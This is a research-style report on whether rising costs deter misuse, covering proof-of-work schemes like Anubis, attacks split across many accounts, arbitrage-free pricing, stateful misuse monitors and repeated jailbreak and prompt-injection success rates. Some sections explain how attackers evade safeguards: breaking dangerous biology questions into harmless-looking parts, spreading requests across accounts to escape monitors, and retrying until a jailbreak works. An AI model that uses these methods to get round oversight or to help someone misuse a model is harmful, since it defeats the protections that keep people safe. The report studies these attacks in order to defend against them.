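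Most of the honest sender's average of 52 seconds comes from the filter's mistakes. The filter wrongly flags only 1% of legitimate messages, but each mistake slows the sender's next 14 messages, so about one honest message in eight takes the full 350 seconds. Sending 14 messages at that rate takes 82 minutes of computing. If the filter wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate mail, the honest average would rise to about 180 seconds, roughly the same as for a spammer who disguised his messages so well that the filter caught only 5% of them.

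Liu and Camp improved a lot on requiring 346 seconds of computing from every sender. But honest senders must still spend 52 seconds, more than the 43.2 that Laurie and Clayton had calculated for spammers who buy their machines, and spammers spend less than seven times as long as honest senders. Liu and Camp themselves say the difference must be an order of magnitude. The simple version has just two levels of work, so most of the benefit comes from the filter and very little from the shape of a curve. Their more complicated version raises the work with volume, and even a well-behaved new address returns to the highest level after 525 messages in a week.

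A mail provider with a filter this accurate could delete suspected spam instead of charging for it. Liu and Camp argue that a charge lets an honest sender get a wrongly flagged message through. This is a good reason to have a charge, but it doesn't show that spammers would stop. Neither Liu and Camp nor Laurie and Clayton observed how spammers responded to a real charge.

### Anubis and the AI crawlers

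AI companies and others were copying websites so aggressively that small servers failed, and in 2025 many website operators began using Anubis, which makes visitors' computers do some computation. The argument for Anubis, in a 404 Media report quoted on Slashdot's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers*, was that the computing cost would be marginal for one reader but prohibitive for a company that visits millions of sites.

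Anubis uses the same kind of hash puzzle as the calibrated system in the previous section, but it counts zeros in hexadecimal digits, so each step in difficulty multiplies the work by 16. The default difficulty is 4, which takes about 65,536 tries. A visitor who solves the puzzle gets a pass that lasts a week.

In *Anubis* (2025), the security researcher Tavis Ormandy calculates that a week's access to every site using the project would cost a crawler approximately $0. He assumes one site for each of the 11,508 people who had starred the project on GitHub. A machine from Google's free tier could try about two million hashes a second, so it would need about 6 minutes to earn access to all of them.

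In *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, Zakaria (2026) estimated how much longer the puzzle takes in an ordinary browser than in a program written for speed. The table uses his assumed speeds and extends them to difficulty 6.

| Difficulty | Average tries | Fast program | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 1.3 milliseconds | 0.13 seconds |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 0.02 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 6 | 16,777,216 | 0.3 seconds | 34 seconds |

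On these figures the attacker has a hundredfold advantage, compared with the factor of four that worried Laurie and Clayton. Zakaria also estimates that if people solve 10 million challenges a day and each takes two seconds, they spend a total of about 230 years waiting every year.

The weekly pass makes the schedule even less suitable as a deterrent, because the work per page falls as a visitor requests more pages, whereas under a superlinear cost it would rise. Someone who reads one page and a crawler that copies 100,000 pages from the same address each solve one puzzle, so the crawler does 1/100,000 as much work per page.

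Crawlers that use many addresses pay more. Symbiote, a commenter on the discussion site Hacker News, described a site that had answered over a million requests from more than 500,000 addresses, apparently belonging to hacked computers. Another commenter replied that such a crawler would need 500,000 passes, one for each address. At Ormandy's speed, getting them would take a little over four hours on one small machine, which might cost 10 cents. Even a small charge for each address could lead a crawler to use fewer of them, but 10 cents is unlikely to matter to a company that trains AI models.

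Some operators nevertheless saw large effects. The operator of two academic publishing sites, Journal.fi and Edition.fi, said in a forum discussion of *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB* that Anubis had cut traffic by 60–70% with no reports of blocked visitors. However, people who can't get into a site may not report it. Brucker (2025), in *More attacks by dump AI-bots*, also reported "quite some success", but expected crawlers to start solving the puzzles once enough sites used them.

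The critics' arithmetic and the operators' experience are compatible, because the computation required doesn't seem to be what stopped the crawlers. Iaso, who wrote Anubis, explains in *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* that the most common crawlers can't run JavaScript, the programming language in which browsers receive the puzzle, so they fail however easy it is. Anubis lets through any crawler dedicated enough to solve it. It mostly blocked what this report calls unprepared crawlers, and some of their owners may have decided that upgrading wasn't worth the trouble. In *Why does Anubis use Proof-of-Work?*, Iaso also calls the puzzle a "good enough" placeholder, meant to allow time for better ways of recognising automated browsers.

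Some crawlers did adapt. In August 2025, the code-hosting service Codeberg warned that they were getting through, and moelf shared the warning on Hacker News in a post titled *It seems like the AI crawlers learned how to solve the Anubis challenges*. Ryabitsev-Prime, an administrator of the Linux kernel project's websites, found evidence that bots were solving difficulty 5, and said that at difficulty 6 the site was usable only by "extremely patient people". One person replied that a laptop had once needed more than three minutes to get in. The administrator had run into Laurie and Clayton's problem, since the next difficulty level would drive away readers before it hindered the crawlers.

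A commenter called tptacek, responding to flexagoon's *You Don't Need Anubis*, points out that requiring computation for each attempt works well for protecting passwords. Someone guessing passwords makes millions of wrong guesses for every right one, while the owner types the password once, so the attacker has to do nearly all the computation. A crawler, by contrast, gets useful content each time it does the computation.

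### Certain charges and severe ones

Anubis requires nearly every visitor to do a small, predictable amount of computation. A steeply rising cost relies on much larger amounts that only a few people should ever face, and these deter an attacker only if she expects to face them.

In Becker's model, a 1 in 2 chance of losing $2,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 million equally deter someone who cares only about the average loss, which is $1,000 in both cases. If real attackers behaved this way, a defender with a poor detector could compensate by making the cost rise more steeply at the high end.

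Research on crime suggests that people don't respond this way. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence in 2013, and his later chapter, *Deterrence*, concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters crime more effectively than the severity of punishment. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarizes the 2013 review, calls the certainty of getting caught a "vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Even draconian punishment does little to deter criminals who think they are unlikely to be caught. According to the Office of Justice Programs' version of the summary, one reason is that criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes.

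The comparison with safeguards is imperfect. When everyone must solve a puzzle or pay a fee in advance, the burden is certain, so Nagin's finding doesn't count against it. An organised group that probes a safeguard every day may also know how much work or money each attempt takes better than a burglar knows sentencing law. The finding applies more directly when a hard puzzle or large fee depends on an uncertain score, or on an investigation that may never happen. In the tests of calibrated proof of work, for example, the attacker with ordinary-looking images never reached the steep part of the curve.

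Suppose a detector gives a high score to only 1% of large attacks, and a high score costs the attacker $10,000, so her expected cost is $100. The defender can raise that to $200 by doubling the charge or by catching 2% of attacks. If attackers resemble the offenders in Nagin's research, catching more attacks will deter them better than doubling the charge. It also avoids doubling the charge for honest users whom the detector wrongly flags.

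## Splitting one attack into many small requests

When charges rise faster than linearly, only an attacker who asks for everything in one request pays the highest ones. If she can divide the attack into smaller requests, and the service prices each one separately, she pays less in total.

If an attacker divides an attack of size x into k equal pieces, each piece costs c(x/k) and the whole attack costs k × c(x/k). Under the quadratic schedule, ax², the total is ax²/k, so ten pieces together cost a tenth as much as a single request. The total approaches zero as k grows.

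The table shows the total cost of an attack of size 10.

| Number of pieces | Linear, x | Quadratic, x² | Exponential, 2ˣ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 10 | 50 | 62 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 7.2 |

Splitting saves nothing under the linear schedule. Under the exponential one, splitting the attack in two removes 94% of the cost, but further splitting never brings the total below about 6.9, because even tiny requests cost about 0.69 per unit. The quadratic total has no such floor, because its cost per unit approaches zero as requests shrink. In general, the floor is x times the cost per unit of the smallest requests, and designers keep that cost low to spare honest users.

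A different superlinear curve would not avoid the problem. Each piece is smaller than the whole, so it has a lower average cost per unit. For two pieces of size x and y,

c(x) + c(y) < x · c(x + y)/(x + y) + y · c(x + y)/(x + y) = c(x + y).

A shop that sold one egg for 10 cents and a dozen for $5 would have the same problem. Nobody would buy the dozen.

Davis's harmonic wall formula, R^(d²), shows how much an attacker could save by splitting an attack. His specification doesn't charge anyone this amount, but if it did, with R = 1.618, one request at distance 10 from trusted behaviour would cost about 8 × 10²⁰, while ten requests at distance 1 would cost about 16 in total. Smaller pieces wouldn't help, because each request would cost at least 1, so a hundred requests at distance 0.1 would cost about 100. But even with this minimum, the total wouldn't rise steeply with the size of the attack.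 An attack ten times as large would cost about 162 if the attacker sent it as a hundred requests at distance 1.

All these calculations assume that harm adds up across requests, so that ten requests of size 1 give the attacker as much as one of size 10. This is true of a spammer's messages, but it is much less clear that ten small departures from trusted behaviour achieve as much as one large departure.

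### Sellers of data have the same problem

*A Theory of Pricing Private Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2012) examines a similar problem in the pricing of data. A seller answers statistical questions about a database and adds random noise to protect the people in it. Buyers can pay more for less noise. In one example, an answer whose noise has a variance of 10 costs $5, and an answer with a variance of 1 costs $200. A sensible buyer purchases the noisier answer ten times for $50 and averages the results, which reduces the variance to 1.

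This is a form of arbitrage, and Li and colleagues define the prices that rule it out. Suppose a buyer can work out the answer to a query Q from the answers to Q₁, …, Qₘ. A price p is arbitrage-free if, in every such case,

p(Q) ≤ p(Q₁) + … + p(Qₘ).

If a purchase is measured by its accuracy, defined as one divided by the variance, then buying n copies of an answer gives n times the accuracy. To prevent arbitrage, a seller can therefore charge at most n times as much for n times the accuracy. A superlinear price schedule charges more, so it always allows arbitrage.

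In another of their examples, a noisy answer costs $1 and an exact one costs $10,000. An answer 100 times as accurate as the $1 one can't cost more than $100, because a buyer could average 100 of the $1 answers instead. The formula they propose charges $99.94. The exact answer can cost far more because no finite number of noisy answers averages out to a guaranteed exact one. In general, a seller can safely charge a high price for a product when buyers can't get the same thing by combining cheaper ones.

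*The Design of Arbitrage-Free Data Pricing Schemes* (Deep and Koutris, 2016) describes a buyer who opens two accounts and asks part of her question from each. To prevent this kind of arbitrage, a bundle of queries must never cost more than its parts. The paper also says that a seller should price everything a buyer has asked so far as one bundle, instead of adding up separate prices. With arbitrage-free prices this never raises the bill, so an honest buyer wants the seller to recognise her when she comes back. A superlinear price makes the bundle cost more than its parts, which gives an attacker a reason to look like a new customer every time.

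*Arbitrage-free Data Pricing* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies sellers whose customers can create several accounts or query a service repeatedly. In one example, a seller charges $1,000 for a list of male customers, $1,000 for a list of female customers and $3,000 for the combined list. An advertiser saves $1,000 by buying the two smaller lists separately.

They also show that it isn't enough to check whether cheap products can exactly reproduce an expensive one, because a cheap bundle that can't may still be more useful for the buyer's decision. The same is probably true of attacks. Someone who already knows most of a procedure needs only the missing parts, so a defender who checked only whether the pieces added up to the complete procedure would miss this attacker.

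Wu and colleagues prove that finding the most profitable arbitrage-free prices is computationally intractable in general, even approximately. But a seller who only wants to remove an arbitrage opportunity can lower the price of the large product. A defender who relies on steep prices can't do this, because the high price of a large attack is what is meant to deter attackers.

### The price of another account

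So far, the service has priced each request separately. Suppose it instead prices the total of each account's requests. Splitting an attack within one account then saves nothing, so the attacker needs several accounts. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one person poses as many.

Let s be the identity price, what it costs her to get one more usable account. This includes any payment card or phone number she needs, and her time. If each account carries a share q of the attack, it costs her c(q) + s, and she needs x/q accounts. Apart from rounding to a whole number of accounts, the cheapest total is

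x × the minimum over q of (c(q) + s)/q.

The minimum depends on the curve and the identity price, but not on x. So the cost of an attack large enough to be worth splitting grows linearly with its size, however steep the curve is.

Under the quadratic schedule, an attacker who puts q units of the attack through each account pays aq + s/q per unit, where s is the price of an account. This cost is lowest when q = √(s/a), where it equals 2√(as). Suppose a is $1, an account costs 10 cents and the attack has size 100. Through one account, the attack costs $10,000. At the best value of q, about 0.316, the attacker uses about 316 accounts and pays about $63, half for the accounts and half in charges. Under the exponential schedule, the same attack costs more than 10³⁰ dollars through one account and about $103 through 177 accounts.

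The table shows how the cost of this attack under the quadratic schedule changes with the identity price.

| Price of an account | Accounts she uses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 316 | $63 |
| $1 | 100 | $200 |
| $10 | 32 | $632 |
| $100 | 10 | $2,000 |
| $1,000 | 3 | $6,333 |
| $5,000 | 1 | $15,000 |

The attack's total cost rises with the square root of the identity price and of the price setting, a, so multiplying either one by 100 makes the attack only 10 times as expensive. At an identity price of $5,000, the attacker no longer saves anything by splitting, but few honest users would pay that to open an account.

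Splitting also removes the supposed advantages of a steep schedule. The attacker in the previous section who valued each unit at $100 stopped at size 50. At 63 cents a unit, she has no reason to stop until she runs out of accounts or things to take. With accounts at 10 cents each, a $1 million budget pays for an attack of size 1.6 million, compared with 1,000 under the quadratic schedule without splitting.

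The attacker who values each unit at $100 would make a $2,500 profit from a single account, so the defender needs an identity price above $2,500 to deter her.

Getting an identity doesn't have to be equally hard for everyone, though. A passport check may take an honest customer ten minutes, while an attacker with 300 accounts needs 300 passports or some way to fool the check. This difference is probably more useful to the defender than a steeper curve, although the check reduces honest users' privacy and shuts out people without documents.

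*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) suggests that AI companies could rely on the identity checks banks already have to make. It also points out that switching between accounts can itself look suspicious. If a company closes accounts after refused requests, the attacker also needs spare accounts, which raises the effective price of each one.

Dziedzic and colleagues propose charging for each query regardless of account. Attackers would then gain nothing by opening extra accounts, but a thousand similar queries would cost only a thousand times as much as one.

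### When the pieces don't add up to the whole

Splitting fails if the harm requires one step that the attacker can't divide. For example, someone who needs administrator rights on a protected computer can't get them by collecting a hundred ordinary permissions. Splitting also fails if the service refuses the small requests as readily as the full one.

If the pieces are also hard to put together, the cost of joining each one adds to the identity price. If an expert charges $100 to join each piece, the attacker in the example above would divide the work into about ten pieces and pay about $2,000, a fifth of the price of the undivided attack. If the attacker can't hire anyone able to join the pieces, splitting doesn't help her.

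Brown and colleagues tested how much these obstacles matter when an attacker uses a language model. They wrote 50 multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology, which strong models with safety training refused and weak models usually got wrong. A small open-weight model divided each question into harmless-looking parts, sent them to a strong model and used the replies to choose an answer. Each attack could call the strong model up to twelve times per question.

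The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly with models current in 2024 and 2025. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, and a model that refuses scores less.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Best splitting attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

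Splitting outperformed jailbreaks by the widest margin on GPT-5, the model that refused most consistently. A jailbreak worked better on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often answered the original questions.

Refusals still gave some protection, since GPT-5 answered only about 48% of the parts. Splitting a question also lost some information. When Brown and colleagues used questions that the strong model was willing to answer, asking in parts produced worse results than asking directly. Assuming that harm adds up perfectly therefore overstates what the attacker gains by splitting, at least in this setting.

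In another respect the test was easy for her, because choosing among four written answers is much simpler than combining partial advice into a working laboratory procedure, where a mistake may show up only after weeks of work. The gains were also smaller on a set of cybersecurity questions, partly because the models refused fewer of those to begin with.

Some real misuse requires almost no combining of answers from separate requests. Brown and colleagues describe a threat report about people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models at each stage of recruitment. These applicants asked for help with cover letters and interview questions, as honest applicants do. The harm came from the false identity, which they did not have to reveal in any single request.

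### Remembering what a user has asked

A defender can respond with stateful monitoring, which judges each request together with earlier ones. The usual measure of such a monitor is its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect monitor.

Brown and colleagues first tested Llama Guard 3, a small model made for spotting unsafe requests, as a monitor that checks one request at a time. It had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the parts of split questions. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76, so the parts were still harder to detect than jailbreaks.

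They then designed a monitor that assesses users. It gives every request a suspicion score, keeps each user's 30 most suspicious requests and asks a language model whether they suggest misuse when taken together. Users in the tests had each sent between 10 and 400 requests. The AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, a larger model, as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard.

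Keeping the most suspicious requests works better than keeping the most recent ones, because an attacker can push old requests out of a short history by sending many harmless ones. But when harmless requests made up most of an attacker's traffic, even the improved monitor could catch her only by wrongly flagging many more honest users. A steep schedule charges almost nothing for harmless requests, so it does little to discourage attackers from using them as cover.

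A later benchmark, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), reports higher scores but also shows that they are hard to act on. It tested monitors on conversations between users and AI agents. In the harmful conversations, the user split a goal into three to thirteen requests, most often about seven. A monitor that saw only the agent's current message had an AUC of 0.90, and one that read the whole conversation had an AUC of 0.96.

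When set to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations, the second monitor caught 96% of harmful ones. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, then out of a million conversations the monitor would catch about 96 of the 100 harmful ones and could flag up to 100,000 harmless ones. A company that imposed a large charge on every flagged user would mostly be charging honest people. A stricter threshold would flag fewer of them but miss more attacks.

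Pramod and colleagues also checked when the monitors flagged conversations. They counted a flag as well timed if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before it carried out the user's final goal. The monitor with the AUC of 0.96 produced well-timed flags in only 17% of harmful conversations, and the best monitor did so in about 50%. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often during preparation that did no direct harm.

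An early flag may still stop an attack, but a defender who charges at that point is charging for steps an honest user might also take. If the defender waits for clearer evidence, the attacker may already have what she wanted by the time the charge arrives, and she can abandon the account instead of paying.

These results may also overstate how well the monitors work. A single language model wrote the agent's side of every conversation, and Pramod and colleagues say that good performance on the benchmark doesn't show that a monitor would withstand deliberate attempts to evade it, which a determined attacker would make.

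### Linking one account to another

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) observes that stateful monitors have done well in tests where they could see the whole history that the attacker was drawing on. Separate accounts hide that history, so a monitor that tracks each user is no help if the company mistakes one attacker for 316 different people.

The attack of size 100 through 316 accounts costs $63 if the defender links none of them. If the defender discovers that half of the accounts belong together and prices them as one, those accounts carry an attack of size 50, so the charge on them is $2,500 and the total rises to about $2,550. If the defender links only a tenth of the accounts, the total is about $160. The charge on the linked accounts grows with the square of the share linked, so the defender has to link most of the accounts to restore much of the original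 price. These figures assume that the defender links the accounts in time to collect.

Several designs from 2026 try to link related requests by their content. The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) groups related activity from different accounts. When a group reaches a critical threshold, a language model reads its conversations together and decides whether they form a campaign. This reserves the expensive review for the few groups that look most suspicious.

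*TwinGate* (2026) assumes that the defender can't reliably tell who sent a request, and compares each request with all earlier traffic. The defence in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) searches other sessions for requests that seem to serve the same aim, even if they are worded differently, before classifying the new one. To detect people copying a model, *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) compares a batch of incoming queries with a sample of ordinary traffic. The batch may mix queries from many users, so the defender doesn't need to know which accounts belong together, but the attacker's queries may be only a small part of it.

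All of these designs risk overcharging honest people who happen to want the same thing. A hundred students with the same chemistry assignment will send related questions from a hundred accounts in the same week. If a defender merged their requests and applied a superlinear price to the total, each student would pay far more than she would alone. Under the quadratic schedule, a hundred merged requests of size 1 would cost $10,000 together, or $100 per student instead of $1.

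### What attackers have done

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a cyber espionage campaign it called GTG-1002, whose operators used Claude. According to Brown and colleagues' summary of the report, the operators split multi-stage break-ins into requests that each looked plausible in isolation, and kept track of the operation across sessions. Anthropic responded in part by finding and banning the accounts involved.

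Anthropic's report is good evidence that capable attackers split their work and that a company can sometimes reconnect the pieces. It is weaker evidence about the effect of price. The report didn't specify how the operators spread their activity over accounts, so we can't estimate how much the accounts added to their costs. The bans blocked the operators from using those accounts, and there is no sign that the cost of using Claude had deterred them.

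*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) reports figures from Anthropic's 2026 account of people copying its models. The largest campaign ran more than 151 million exchanges in three months through more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 43,000 exchanges per account, or several hundred a day. The volume made the accounts conspicuous, and the fixed prompt they all used made it possible to link them.

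Suppose each account had paid a steeply rising charge of a millionth of a dollar times the square of its number of exchanges. A customer with 1,000 exchanges over the three months would have paid $1.

| How the copiers spread 151 million exchanges | Total charge |
|---|---|
| One account | $23 billion |
| 3,500 accounts | $6.5 million |
| 151,000 accounts | $151,000 |

If accounts cost $1 each, the last row is the cheapest option, at $302,000 including the accounts. A bill of $6.5 million might have deterred some copiers, but it would have given the others a strong reason to spread their requests over more accounts, making them harder to spot by volume. A steeply rising charge on each account can therefore make the defender's monitoring less effective, unless the supply of accounts is limited.

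Some operators already spread their traffic across many accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* also describes a relay, a service that passes on requests from its own customers. The relay forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. The hypothetical charge above would have come to about $17 for the whole operation.

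A monitor that looks only at requests can't distinguish a relay's accounts from ordinary ones if they send the same mix of requests that the relay's customers would have sent themselves. The paper assumes that the mix is the same, but a relay that combines several people's conversations in one account might be detectable because the account jumps between topics.

A company can also test whether one operator controls a suspected group of accounts by slowing them during randomly chosen periods and checking whether the work moves to other accounts. In the paper's experiments, however, a legitimate team that automatically switched to spare accounts when one slowed down triggered the test 82–98% of the time. The test also needs twelve weekly periods, about as long as the largest copying campaign lasted, whereas the relay forwarded its 300,000 requests in ten days.

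## Repeating cheap attempts until one succeeds

An attacker who can't split an attack can instead repeat the full-size request until it succeeds. This works when failed requests are cheap, however much the service would charge for a successful one.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

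1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt costs m and succeeds with probability p, an attacker who stops at the first success makes 1/p attempts on average and pays m/p. At 5 cents per attempt and a 1% chance of success each time, she makes an average of 100 attempts and pays $5. To have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, she needs to budget for 299 attempts, or $14.95.

| Chance per attempt | Average attempts | Average cost at 5 cents each | Attempts for a 95% chance |
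|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | $0.50 | 29 |
| 1% | 100 | $5 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $50 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | $500 | 29,956 |

On these assumptions, an attacker can expect to spend $500 getting past a safeguard that stops 99.99% of attempts. She doesn't have to be unusually determined to keep trying. If the first attempt was worth 5 cents to her, so is the second, because the failure hasn't changed her chances or the value of success.

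A steep cost schedule can make repetition very expensive if it applies to every attempt. At $100 per attempt and a 1% chance of success, the attacker pays $10,000 on average. But if the service applies the steep charge only to requests it answers, each failure still costs her 5 cents. The successful attempt is often one whose risk was scored too low, so the charge for it may be low too. If failures also don't raise the risk score of later requests, the hundredth attempt costs no more than the first, and the whole search costs about $5.

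### Some requests are much harder than others

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose instead that each attempt succeeds 10% of the time for half of all harmful requests and 0.1% of the time for the other half. An attacker who made 100 attempts at a request would almost always succeed at least once if it was in the first half, but only about 10% of the time if it was in the second, or 55% of the time overall. Applying the formula to the average success rate of about 5% would give 99%.

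Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied this effect in records of repeated jailbreak attempts. The attempts covered 159 harmful prompts and several models, including versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini that are now old. For each prompt, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. But the average over all prompts usually followed a power law, which means that after k attempts it was roughly proportional to k⁻ᵇ for some constant b. (The precise result concerns the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is almost the same as the failure rate when failures are rare.)

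The difference is large after many attempts. If p is always 1%, about 230 more attempts cut the failure rate to a tenth. Under a power law, the attacker must multiply her total number of attempts by ten to get the same reduction if b = 1, and by a hundred if b = 0.5.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law appears when enough prompts have a tiny but non-zero chance of success. Specifically, the density of single-attempt success rates p has to be proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ near zero. Under mild conditions, a power law also implies such a distribution. Llama 3 8B, a small model, had no such group of very hard prompts. Repeated attempts succeeded on all 159 prompts, and the attempts' average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

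An attacker who doesn't know how hard her request is can learn from her failures. Suppose she starts by thinking that p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After n failures, she should put the chance of success on the next attempt at 1/(n + 2). After 98 failures that is 1%, so another 5-cent attempt makes sense only if success is worth more than $5 to her. Repeated failure can therefore deter her, but it deters casual attackers first. Someone who values success at $1,000 should keep going for almost 20,000 failures.

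### Reported success after many attempts

Attempts can also fail together. If ten attempts use the same trick and the safeguard detects it, all ten fail, and the attacker learns little more than she would from one.

When AI companies release a model, they publish a system card describing how they tested it. They report some results in these cards by number of attempts. Most of these results are about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, e-mail or file that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. The last column of the table shows what the formula predicts from the success rate of a single attempt.

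| Model attacked | One attempt | Number of attempts | Reported success | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The rows come from three different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models. The Opus 4.5 figures, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, are for very strong attacks in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The Opus 4.6 figures, which VentureBeat took from the model's February 2026 system card, are for an agent using a graphical interface without extra safeguards. With safeguards, the success rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment,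 no attack on the same model succeeded.

The last three rows come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which used a benchmark of attacks collected in a public competition. According to TechFeed, the benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and replaced an older one that had become too easy for Claude models.

Repetition raises the success rate in every row, but by less than the formula predicts. The overall figures don't show whether the shortfall arises because some scenarios are harder than others or because attempts tend to fail together. More detailed results in the Opus 5 system card suggest that success depends heavily on the scenario.

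In one test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, 0.54% of the attempts succeeded, or about 15 out of 2,800, all in the same scenario. At that average rate, an attacker would expect to need about 185 attempts to succeed once. In the scenario where some succeeded, she would expect to need only about 13, while in each of the others all 200 attempts failed.

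In two other tests, the attacker also broke fewer scenarios than it would have if every attempt had been equally likely to succeed. In 40 coding scenarios, again with 200 attempts each, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker broke 13 scenarios instead of the expected 27 or so. In 129 web-browsing scenarios with ten attempts each, 3.7% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker broke 11 scenarios instead of about 40.

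Anthropic repeated the browsing test with two more safeguards, one screening what the agent reads and one blocking dangerous actions. None of the 1,290 attempts succeeded. This is a strong result, but even if the attempts were independent, a true success rate of 0.2% would produce no successes about 8% of the time.

These tests favoured the attacker in some ways. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they want to attack, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. But the attacker in the coding test had practised on earlier models, not Opus 5, so one who could practise on Opus 5 might do better.

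More recent results are less detailed. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, that model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test reported. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives averages for GPT-5.6 Sol. About 0.05% of direct attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded, compared with 3.77% of attacks hidden in material the model read. An average of 3.77% could mean that attacks succeed on most targets after a few dozen attempts, or that they succeed almost at once on a few targets and hardly ever on the rest.

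Prompt injection also creates a problem for any cost schedule, because the agent that reads the hidden instructions is working for the victim. A service that charged more for risky activity would bill the victim, while the attacker would pay only to put the instructions where an agent will find them.

### From a small test to a large deployment

A company may test a few thousand requests and then serve billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict from small tests how often rare failures would occur at a larger scale. A model's answers vary, so they estimated the probability that each query would produce a harmful answer, even when the model usually refused it. If n queries have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, and someone sends each of them once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

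1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

A few queries can account for most of this risk. Suppose 999 queries each have a 0.01% chance of success and one more has a 20% chance. An attacker who sends all 1,000 has about a 28% chance of at least one success, compared with less than 10% without the 20% query. An attacker who tries many different prompts is partly searching for a query like that.

Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows. They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. When they extrapolated the pattern from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

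A forecast that could be off by a factor of ten either way is useful for deciding whether a model needs more protection, but it's too rough for setting a price. If the forecast chance of success is 0.1% per attempt and each attempt costs 5 cents, the expected cost of a success is $50, but the true figure could be anywhere from $5 to $500. Jones and colleagues also assumed that attackers don't adapt their queries in response to refusals. In most experiments, they estimated the chance of a specific harmful answer or keyword, which is easier to measure than whether an answer would help someone.

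### What an attacker learns from a refusal

Attackers who adapt can use each refusal to choose the next attempt. Researchers have studied this for simpler systems such as spam filters, where a spammer can send messages to her own test account and see which ones arrive.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many such queries a spammer needs to find a message that gets through and is close to the one she wants to send. They scored each message by how much she had to change it, so her best option is a message that gets through with the smallest change.

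Their theorems cover linear classifiers, which give each feature of a message a weight, add up the weights and flag the message if the total is too high. For features measured on a continuous scale, the spammer can get as close to the smallest possible change as she likes. The number of queries she needs grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the numbers that describe the filter and her starting messages. For yes-or-no features, such as whether a word appears, a polynomial number of queries is enough to find a message with at most twice the smallest possible number of changes, if every change counts equally.

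Both results assume that the spammer knows which features the filter uses, can submit any combination of them, and starts with one message that the filter flags and one that it accepts. They also assume that the filter doesn't change while she tests it.

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to filters for which either the flagged messages or the accepted ones form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two members stays inside the set. The paper also assumes known features, unrestricted queries and a fixed filter that always gives the same answer to the same message.

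Suppose the flagged set is convex, there are D features, and the size of a change is the weighted sum of the changes to each feature. The spammer knows that the smallest change that works is between C⁺ and C⁻, and wants to find one that is at most a fraction ε larger. The number of halving steps this takes is

L = log₂[log(C⁻/C⁺) / log(1 + ε)], rounded up.

The paper's basic method needs at most 2DL queries, and a better one needs on the order of L + D√L. The paper also proves that no method can guarantee success with fewer than D or L queries, whichever is larger.

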